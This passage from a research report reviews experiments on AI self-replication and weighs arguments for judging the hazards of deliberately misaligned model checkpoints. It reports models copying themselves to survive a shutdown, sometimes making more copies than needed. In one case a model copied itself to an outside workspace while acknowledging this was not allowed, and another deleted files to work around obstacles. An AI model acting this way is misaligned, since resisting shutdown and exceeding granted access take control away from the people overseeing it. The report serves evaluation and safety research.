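The second paper also reports some results inconsistently. Its introduction says that success rises from 10% to 70% as models grow from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, but its results section gives 30% for Qwen2.5-14B. The 10% may belong to Phi-4, a Microsoft model of about the same size also in the study. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, so the discrepancy matters little. The paper also gives the number of successful models as 11 in the abstract and main results but as nine in several other passages.

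The overall pattern across models is more reliable than any single model's success rate. Across the 32 models, success rate correlated at 0.69 with the average score on LiveBench, a test of general ability. Llama 3.3 70B's milestone score was 4.7 times Llama 3.1 8B's. Since the 70B model can't have exceeded the maximum score, the 8B model got at most 21% of it. This suggests that the 8B model usually failed early, though it doesn't rule out an occasional success.

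### Surviving on the open internet

In 2023, METR defined a broader threat that it called autonomous replication and adaptation. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the model has to earn money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change its strategy when one fails. The Fudan experiments mainly tested whether models could install themselves and, to some extent, adapt. The researchers treat acquiring resources as a separate capability, which they left to future work in their first paper.

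| Requirement | In the second Fudan study | On the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | In the model's own folder | Downloadable for released models, but possibly protected for an unpublished checkpoint |
| Computing power | Free, with a suitable chip | Bought, stolen or obtained by deception |
| Access | Working credentials supplied | Identity checks, payment or a break-in |
| Opposition | None | Security software, administrators and hosting companies |
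| Time | Up to two hours | Long enough to pay for and maintain the copy |

Hardware is a larger obstacle for the models that replicate best. Qwen2.5-72B takes up about 145 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The chip in the second container had only 80 GB of memory, so the copy almost certainly ran in a compressed form. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 36 GB, more than most personal computers can handle. Qwen2.5-14B would need only about 7 GB at 4 bits, so it could run on many more machines, but it succeeded less often.

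Spreading also requires more than one successful copy. Suppose each copy makes *m* attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The number of copies tends to grow only if

*mp* > 1.

At the laboratory rate of 90%, two attempts per copy would be enough, and at 30%, four would be. But *p* on the open internet could be close to zero, and no one has measured it for these models. In the first study, both models completed a short chain, in which a copy made another copy, but the researchers had told the original to pass on the instruction.

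Pan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B under harder conditions, in which they removed essential software from the second machine, blocked network ports the model needed, or left too little disk space. The model got around all three problems, in one case by deleting existing files on the machine. This is evidence that it can adapt to a faulty machine, though the paper gives no success rates for these tests. A faulty machine is also easier to deal with than a defender who responds to what the model does.

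### The dispute over the red line

In their first paper, Pan and colleagues claim that the two models have already crossed the "self-replicating red line" and warn that people could lose control of AI systems as a result. The phrase comes from international statements by scientists and governments warning against AI that copies itself without human approval.

Both models crossed the line if it is defined as producing any running copy without help. But copying alone isn't enough to make an AI system uncontrollable. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and they usually fail once people fix the flaw they rely on. A self-replicating model would be more dangerous if it could find new ways into systems, pay its own costs or do serious harm with its copies. The Fudan studies did not test any of these abilities.

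Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) object in *SOCK* that earlier experiments often leave out persistence (whether a copy keeps running) and give too little weight to limits on computing power and money. They rank replication on a scale from 0 (copying a file) to 5 (managing copies across many systems). On this scale, the first Fudan task is roughly level 1 (starting a new process on the same machine) and the second is roughly level 2 (copying to a neighbouring container).

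*SOCK* includes no tasks above level 2, and it doesn't cover Llama 3 or Qwen2.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each passed only two of its five tasks, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five. GPT-5 is unlikely to be worse than Qwen2.5-72B at copying itself, so these scores probably depend heavily on the instructions, tools and resource limits.

AISI's RepliBench covers more of what a model would need outside the laboratory. Its 20 evaluations include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI reports that the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. AISI concluded that they were unlikely to succeed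 in real conditions.

The best models of 2025 struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine, yet Qwen2.5-72B, a weaker model from 2024, usually managed it in Fudan's test. The most likely explanation is that Fudan's test was much easier, because the model already had credentials and a suitable machine.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR had all found that models failed at tasks related to replication, often because they gave up, repeated themselves or could not correct their mistakes. Pan and colleagues explain their different results by saying that these tests seem to have drawn out too little of the models' ability. They add that the developers did not publish enough about their scaffolds for outsiders to check. Their own scaffold makes the model list what it doesn't know and plan three steps ahead. They also note that the models they tested rank below OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.0 on many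 public leaderboards.

This reply is plausible, since a better scaffold also raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's scores on hacking tasks. But the Fudan researchers changed both the task and the scaffold, so we can't tell from their success which change mattered. One of OpenAI's tasks involved setting up a different model, Mistral 7B, and OpenAI did not accept runs in which o1 had substituted an easier model. Another required payment-style authentication through the Bitcoin network. Running both scaffolds on both tasks would settle much of the dispute, and this is feasible because Fudan published its design.

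### Copying without an instruction

In the main Fudan trials, the models did what the researchers told them, so the success rates measure capability, not a tendency to escape. The first study's shutdown test is similar, because the researchers added code that detected an attempt to stop the model and then ordered the model to replicate.

One test in the second study comes closer to unprompted copying. Qwen2.5-72B read a notice that its current version would be permanently shut down during an upgrade because of the risk of self-replication. The researchers asked it to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" and preserve ongoing processes, and it copied itself to another machine. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the model did this. They call it spontaneous self-replication caused by misalignment, but a simpler reading is that the model took its instructions literally, since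 a copy of the old version would keep running. In December 2025, AISI wrote that there was no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to self-replicate.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency more systematically in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (this Zhang is not the *Cybench* author). They put 21 models in charge of an online service on a cluster, a group of computers managed by shared software, and never told them to replicate. In one scenario the service was overloaded, and in the other an automated process was gradually shutting it down. Each model had ten trials per scenario.

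| Model | Overload: copied itself | Overload: made more copies than needed | Shutdown: copied itself | Shutdown: set up a separate service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

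Copying was a legitimate solution to the overload, and a model needed at least three running copies to complete the task. The worrying result is therefore copying beyond what the task required. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial, but Qwen2.5-72B made 66 copies in total and Claude only 20. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the success rate is a poor measure of risk.

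Excess copying is also a poor predictor of behaviour in other situations. In the shutdown scenario, Qwen2.5-72B never made too many copies, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 90% of trials. None of the Llama or Qwen2.5 models set up a separate service that would have survived the shutdown, so their extra copies would have disappeared with the original.

A zero in this table doesn't prove that a model can't copy itself. Llama 3.3 70B never did so under overload but did in four of ten trials under threat of shutdown, so its zero under overload must partly reflect its tendency to copy itself in that scenario, not just its ability. The task was also easier than Fudan's in one respect, because in the overload scenario the model could use a standard command to have the management software create more copies.

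*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the same Shanghai laboratory, reports the same rates of 0%, 40% and 100% for the three Qwen2.5 models. The rates probably come from the same trials, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. The laboratory places current AI agents in a "yellow zone" for self-replication, a more moderate judgement than Fudan's "red line".

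### The gap for misaligned checkpoints

All of these experiments used released models, not misaligned checkpoints, and none included Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The evidence is most relevant to checkpoints made from Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, since each of these models made at least one working copy of itself in Fudan's second study. A checkpoint that researchers only question in a chat window can't copy itself, because it can't run commands. The risk arises when they give it tools and network access, for instance to test whether it also misbehaves as an agent.

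As with hacking, researchers could measure the effect of misalignment training by running the same isolated test on the model before and after it. Running the test with and without an instruction to replicate would show changes in the model's tendency to replicate as well as its ability. Ten trials would be far too few, since detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 50%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, would take about 93 trials of each model.

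## Arguments used when a misaligned checkpoint has no verdict of its own

None of the misaligned checkpoints described so far has a published developer verdict, and neither does Qwen2.5. Researchers who want to store, share or run such a checkpoint therefore have to infer its hazards indirectly. They can point to its starting model, to a stronger model that someone has tested, or to the models people can already download. They can also try to build a structured case that the checkpoint cannot cause severe harm.

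### The checkpoint can do no more than its starting model

This argument is that if misalignment training changes what a model tends to do without teaching it anything hazardous, and someone has already measured the starting model's dangerous capabilities, then those results are an upper limit on the checkpoint's dangerous capabilities.

There is good reason to expect such a limit, because anyone who has the starting model can retrain it into the checkpoint with little computing. A verdict on the starting model that accounted for such retraining would therefore cover the checkpoint too. Meta's verdict on Llama 3 does not account for it, because Wan and colleagues did not fine-tune the models before testing whether they could attack a server.

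Most misalignment papers test the first premise only roughly, by requiring misaligned answers to be coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies this requirement to three of Turner and colleagues' checkpoints, made from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to keep garbled text from counting as misaligned. A high coherence score shows that a checkpoint still writes sensible answers, but it could do so even after losing much of its ability in chemistry.

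In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) checked capability directly. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets each, producing 104 checkpoints, and compared every checkpoint with its starting model on science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction following. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Starting model | Change in capability, in points | Change in share of coherent answers, in points | Shift towards harmful CBRN answers |
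|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.7 | −11.1 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | −12.9 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −26.5 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −5.9 | −16.7 | 0.024 |
| Ministral 3 14B | −6.7 | −23.0 | 0.176 |

The study includes no Qwen2.5 model, but it includes Llama 3.3 70B, the starting model for Sheshadri and colleagues' main checkpoints, which had a small average loss of 1.7 points. Such benchmarks can miss a large decline in other abilities. Qwen3-8B's capability score rose slightly while its share of coherent answers fell by more than 25 percentage points, which would matter to anyone relying on the checkpoint's written advice.

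*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a similar pattern in versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained on false facts about Brexit and a German cannabis law. They scored within about one point of the original model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but did five to eight points worse at following instructions than versions trained on the true facts. Most Llama and Qwen2.5 models also had nearly unchanged WMDP scores after training on harmful conversations. Together, these results support the idea that misalignment training rarely adds general knowledge and sometimes damages other skills.

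The argument fails if the training data teaches a hazardous skill. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models mastered the narrow task in their training data before they became misaligned, so a misaligned checkpoint can be better than its starting model at that task. Getting better at giving bad financial advice is harmless, but getting better at hacking would be a problem, and Zhuo and colleagues' training on successful runs did improve hacking. Among the 49 datasets that Domingues and colleagues collected from earlier work, the subjects closest to a severe hazard are insecure code and bad security advice. Both teach mistakes rather than successful attacks, but only a test could show whether they also improve a model's hacking.

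Misalignment training can also weaken refusals, so the upper limit has to come from the starting model with its refusals removed.

The last column of the table comes from what appears to be the closest thing to a published hazard test of such checkpoints. Domingues and colleagues gave each model 400 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of these, 93 were openly adversarial requests and 307 were WMDP questions without the answer options. Two language models judged whether each coherent answer was harmful. If *r* is the rate of harmful answers before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

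(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A shift of 0.080 means that training closed 8% of the gap between the original rate and 100%, so a model that started at 20% would end at 26.4%. The 0.080 shift was the smallest of the eight that Domingues and colleagues measured for Llama 3.3 70B.

The test measures whether a checkpoint gives a harmful answer, not whether the answer is correct, so a confident but wrong answer could count against the model as much as a correct one. WMDP has an answer key, so researchers could grade the same answers for accuracy, and that part of the test would then also measure capability.

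Other results suggest many of the answers might be wrong. The shift towards hallucination, or making up facts, was 0.406 for Llama 3.3 70B, about five times the shift for weapons. A checkpoint that invents more facts is less useful to an attacker. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and an average over 13 datasets can hide a checkpoint that behaves quite differently.

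### A stronger model was tested and judged low-risk

Llama 3.1 405B is the obvious model for this argument, because Meta tested it more thoroughly than any other Llama 3 model and called the risk low. To apply that verdict to a weaker model, someone has to show that the verdict is right, that the other model is weaker, and that models with less general ability are also less dangerous.

The verdict is open to dispute because Meta's trials had limits and Brent and McKelvey reached a more worrying assessment of the same model. These doubts remain when the verdict is applied to a smaller model, although it could be slightly too optimistic about the original model and still be right about the smaller one.

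Ranking the models requires a general capability index, which combines several benchmark scores into one. A simple one is the average of the four scores in Alibaba's comparison, which cover broad knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and writing short programs. The next table compares this average with the hazard-related scores reported earlier.

| Model | Simple index | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench, one attempt |
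|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71.8 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 68.3 | – | – | 6.5% to 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4 | 0.67 | 0.56 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 0.53 | 0.46 | – |

The inference from Llama 3.1 405B to Llama 3.1 8B is the easiest to defend. The 8B model scores 20 points lower on the index and clearly lower on both WMDP subjects. The two models also come from the same developer and generation, so their training was probably similar.

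The index is a poor guide to some hazards when comparing models across the two families. Qwen2.5-7B is 12 points above Llama 3.1 8B on the index but scores no higher in chemistry. Qwen2.5-32B ranks slightly above Llama 3.1 405B, mainly because of its mathematics score, although it scores much lower on WMDP's chemistry questions. An index with less weight on mathematics would reverse their order.

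How far apart two models need to be depends on how closely hazard follows general ability. In the Fudan researchers' second self-replication study, the correlation between success and a general benchmark was 0.69. Suppose that both scores are normally distributed and have this correlation *r*. If one model is *g* standard deviations ahead on the general benchmark, the chance that it is also ahead on the hazard test is

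Φ(*rg* / √(2(1 − *r*²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Lead on the general benchmark, in standard deviations | Chance of also leading on the hazard test |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 98% |

When the lead is small, the ranking is hardly better than chance. The true correlation may be stronger than measured, because the Fudan success rates came from only ten trials per model and random error lowers a correlation. But the correlation could also be weaker for another hazard. The table supports using the argument for models that are far apart, such as the 405B and 8B models, but not for models that are close together.

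Even a large lead can disappear when the weaker model is cheaper to run. Computing per word of output is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so an attacker could run the 8B model about 50 times for the price of one run of the 405B model. If the larger model solves a task in 20% of attempts, the smaller one would match it with a success rate of just 0.45% per attempt, since

1 − (1 − 0.0045)^50 ≈ 20%.

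This requires independent attempts, a target that can be reset and a task that the small model sometimes solves. Being cheaper gives the small model no such advantage when the task is to give laboratory advice over months.

The argument is much weaker for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct because the model is specialised for code. It ranks below Llama 3.1 405B on the simple index, but it scores higher on short programs and about the same on Cybench. Meta's verdict on Llama 3.1 405B is therefore a poor basis for judging the hacking risk of Betley and colleagues' best-known checkpoint.

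This argument is stronger for the Coder model's chemical and biological risk, because the model's science score is more than nine points lower and nothing about its training on code suggests unusual knowledge of laboratory work. The conclusion is still an inference, since there is no WMDP score for the model.

Specialised models can also respond differently to misalignment training. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that, within the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in coder variants. This finding concerns tendency rather than capability, but it is another reason not to treat the Coder model as a slightly weaker version of a general one.

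### The checkpoint adds little to what people can already download

Even a dangerous checkpoint has a marginal risk close to zero if attackers can already get a better model just as easily.

*Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), applies this reasoning to open-weight models in general. NTIA concluded that no model then available gave more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. It described the marginal risk for hacking as unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. It expected the largest near-term effect to be in phishing and other forms of deception.

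NTIA also said researchers still needed to find out how altering an open model compares with getting around a closed model's safeguards, and how the answer depends on the model's size and the user's expertise. It recommended judging chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, so a finding that a checkpoint adds nothing to chemical risk would not settle the other three.

Reflection based its release decision for Beam on the same idea, but it mainly compared Beam with other open models, whereas NTIA compared open models with the internet, closed models and existing hacking tools. Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Under its framework, "Limited" means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the range of threats compared with similar open models.

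In the trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. None had studied a science or technical subject. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using only their assigned model. An expert graded each plan on 14 points, with extra credit for getting further through the sequence of steps.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
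|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without this person, the group's mean would be 1.1. The trial is therefore weak evidence that Beam is less helpful than Kimi K3. Even if one novice in ten could score that high with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

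Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, although the trial did not compare either model with the internet alone. The low scores suggest that most such novices would get little help from either model in five hours. But one capable attacker matters more than the average of ten, and the scores are much weaker evidence about the rare person who does well.

For a checkpoint made from Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, the best evidence is the progress of other open models, especially at hacking. In Reflection's tests, the two strongest open models solved 31 of 50 private hacking tasks without human help. That comparison included no Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 models, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's results on Cybench make it unlikely that a checkpoint built from it would solve nearly as many.

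A checkpoint's willingness to do harm also adds little, because someone who wants a malicious chatbot doesn't need a misaligned checkpoint. NTIA cites an estimate that removing the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model cost less than $200. Li and colleagues also compared four checkpoints trained on insecure code with their unmodified starting models, which were instructed to act maliciously. On a malice scale from 0 to 100, the checkpoints' answers averaged 27.7, compared with 49.9 for the instructed models.

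The main objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a developer may release a model if it improves attack plans by less than ten percentage points over the best model already available. If each of five successive models adds nine points, all five pass, yet together they improve the plans by 45 points.

This is a serious objection to releasing a new model near the frontier. It has less force against a checkpoint made from a 2024 model, which is too weak to raise the baseline for anyone else. But the argument for releasing a Qwen2.5 checkpoint gets stronger every year because the world around it becomes more dangerous, while the checkpoint itself doesn't change. A low marginal risk is therefore not evidence that the checkpoint is harmless.

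A falling baseline is less of a concern because, as NTIA points out, a developer can't feasibly reverse the release of weights. Governments might make some models harder to find, but people who already have copies would keep them.

A better reason for caution is that the checkpoint can run on weaker hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about 250 GB, while a Qwen2.5-14B checkpoint takes up about 7 GB. An attacker who can't rent a powerful server, or doesn't want to leave a record of doing so, might still be able to run the checkpoint. For that attacker, the checkpoint should be compared with small current models. Domingues and colleagues included two in their study, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, but did not measure how useful either would be to an attacker.

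The argument also doesn't cover people who use a checkpoint without knowing what it is. Someone who downloads a checkpoint with a hidden loyalty, believing it to be an ordinary assistant, would otherwise have used the normal Llama 3.3 70B, so the existence of a better hacking model doesn't make them any safer.

### The model is unable to cause the harm

The other arguments compare the checkpoint with something else. An inability safety case is a direct claim that the model can't cause the harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They discuss four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

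- **Inability:** the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe.
- **Control:** strong enough measures would prevent it from doing so.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisors judge that the system is safe. This applies if AI becomes much more powerful.

Clymer and colleagues also describe how developers could combine these arguments, but few combinations are available for a misaligned checkpoint. Its creators deliberately trained it to behave badly, which rules out trustworthiness, and 2024 models are too weak to make deference relevant. Control could work while the weights stay on an isolated computer, but once the creators publish them, only the inability argument remains.

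*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a typical inability argument, in which a developer argues that a system is safe because it does not cross any of a set of capability thresholds. The paper predicts that early safety cases will rely mostly on inability, because such arguments are relatively well established, but that this will change as models improve and cross the thresholds. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 are old enough that inability may still be true for some harms, even though it is no longer plausible for the best models.

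A convincing case for a particular checkpoint would need at least five parts:

1. **A defined harm and setting,** including whether the model acts alone or helps a person, and what tools it has.
2. **A necessary ability,** something the model would have to be able to do for the harm to occur.
3. **A test of that ability,** with a score below which the harm is implausible.
4. **A serious attempt to reach that score,** with refusals removed, a good scaffold and many attempts.
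5. **A safety margin,** to allow for whatever the testers overlooked.

One advantage of this structure is that a single missing ability can be enough to rule out an attack. If a model can't get into a computer network, it can't encrypt the files on it, however well it writes encryption software. Testers therefore don't have to examine every stage of an attack, but they do have to be sure that nobody else can supply the missing ability. That is difficult when the threat is a person using the model, because a skilled hacker could break into the network and leave the rest to the model.

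For Qwen2.5, outsiders would have to assemble the case themselves, because Alibaba's reports define no thresholds and contain no hazard tests. The next table shows what evidence has been published.

| Harm | Evidence for inability | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological or chemical weapon | None that is strong, since WMDP scores in biology are high | A trial with people, or a graded test of long practical advice |
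| Serious hacking without human help | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solves at most a tenth of the Cybench tasks per attempt | A thorough effort to raise its score on the hard tasks, and results for other sizes |
| Self-replication on the open internet | Some of the stronger models of 2025 struggled with related tasks | Tests of whether Qwen2.5 can obtain money, machines and access |

The safety case is closest to complete for hacking. It is reasonable to assume that attacking a well-defended network requires the ability to solve professional-level tasks, which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct mostly lacks. Wei and colleagues achieved their gain of more than 40% with little compute, but on high school tasks, so a safety case would need to repeat that effort on Cybench or a harder benchmark and explain why a given score is low enough.

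For biology and chemistry, high WMDP scores are evidence against a claim of inability. Qwen2.5 may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. The 2026 laboratory trial found no significant gain with stronger models, but that is far from enough to show total inability.

Qwen2.5-32B has already copied itself in a laboratory, so an argument against self-replication risk would have to rest on obstacles outside the laboratory, such as paying for a server or keeping a copy running when someone tries to remove it.

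Neither family has a complete inability case for any of these harms. Llama 3 comes closer because it has more of the necessary parts, including Meta's trials with people and autonomous attack test. But Meta made its judgements without a published threshold and did not try to draw out the models' full ability in the attack test.

### Improving scaffolds and actions nobody asked for

The software around a downloaded checkpoint keeps improving even though its weights stay the same. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scored higher on Cybench with a better scaffold. Reflection acknowledges that a stronger scaffold could materially raise Beam's hacking scores, since the scaffold it used was not tuned for security work.

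This affects an inability case most. A model could cross a threshold years after the test without any change to its weights, so the case needs a date, and the model needs a new test when scaffolds improve substantially. Comparisons with other models stay valid longer because better scaffolds usually help those models too. They can still change if a scaffold helps one model more than another. For instance, a program that breaks a task into small steps might help a weak model more than a strong one that already plans well.

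A verdict based on the starting model goes out of date in the same way. Even if the checkpoint remains no more capable than its starting model, a new scaffold could let both do more than the original testers found.

Trials such as Meta's also don't test what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, the situation misalignment researchers care about most. For example, a checkpoint with access to a company's files could delete them even with no attacker involved.

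Reflection tested for this kind of behaviour with simulated tasks that gave a model an opportunity, unrelated to its assignment, to weaken human control over it. Each model ran 16 scenarios 20 times each, while another language model simulated the tools and graded the results. Beam never resisted shutdown. In one scenario, however, it learned that it would be shut down before finishing a job and began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this was not allowed.

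Reflection stresses that these audits measure propensity, not capability, so they can't show whether the copying would have worked against real security. A low score can also mislead. Several other models never tried to copy themselves in this scenario because they didn't notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work, and a more capable model, or the same model in a better scaffold, might notice.

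None of the four arguments works well for a misaligned checkpoint. A stronger model's good behaviour doesn't show how a checkpoint will behave when researchers have trained it to behave badly, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how misaligned it became. The starting model's behaviour doesn't show this either, since the purpose of the training was to change it. The marginal-risk argument doesn't cover accidents, because if a checkpoint damages the network of the laboratory that runs it, the damage is the same whether or not stronger models were available to download. The inability argument could still apply, but only if the testers give the model the same tools and access as the researchers do and measure what it can do without a person's help.
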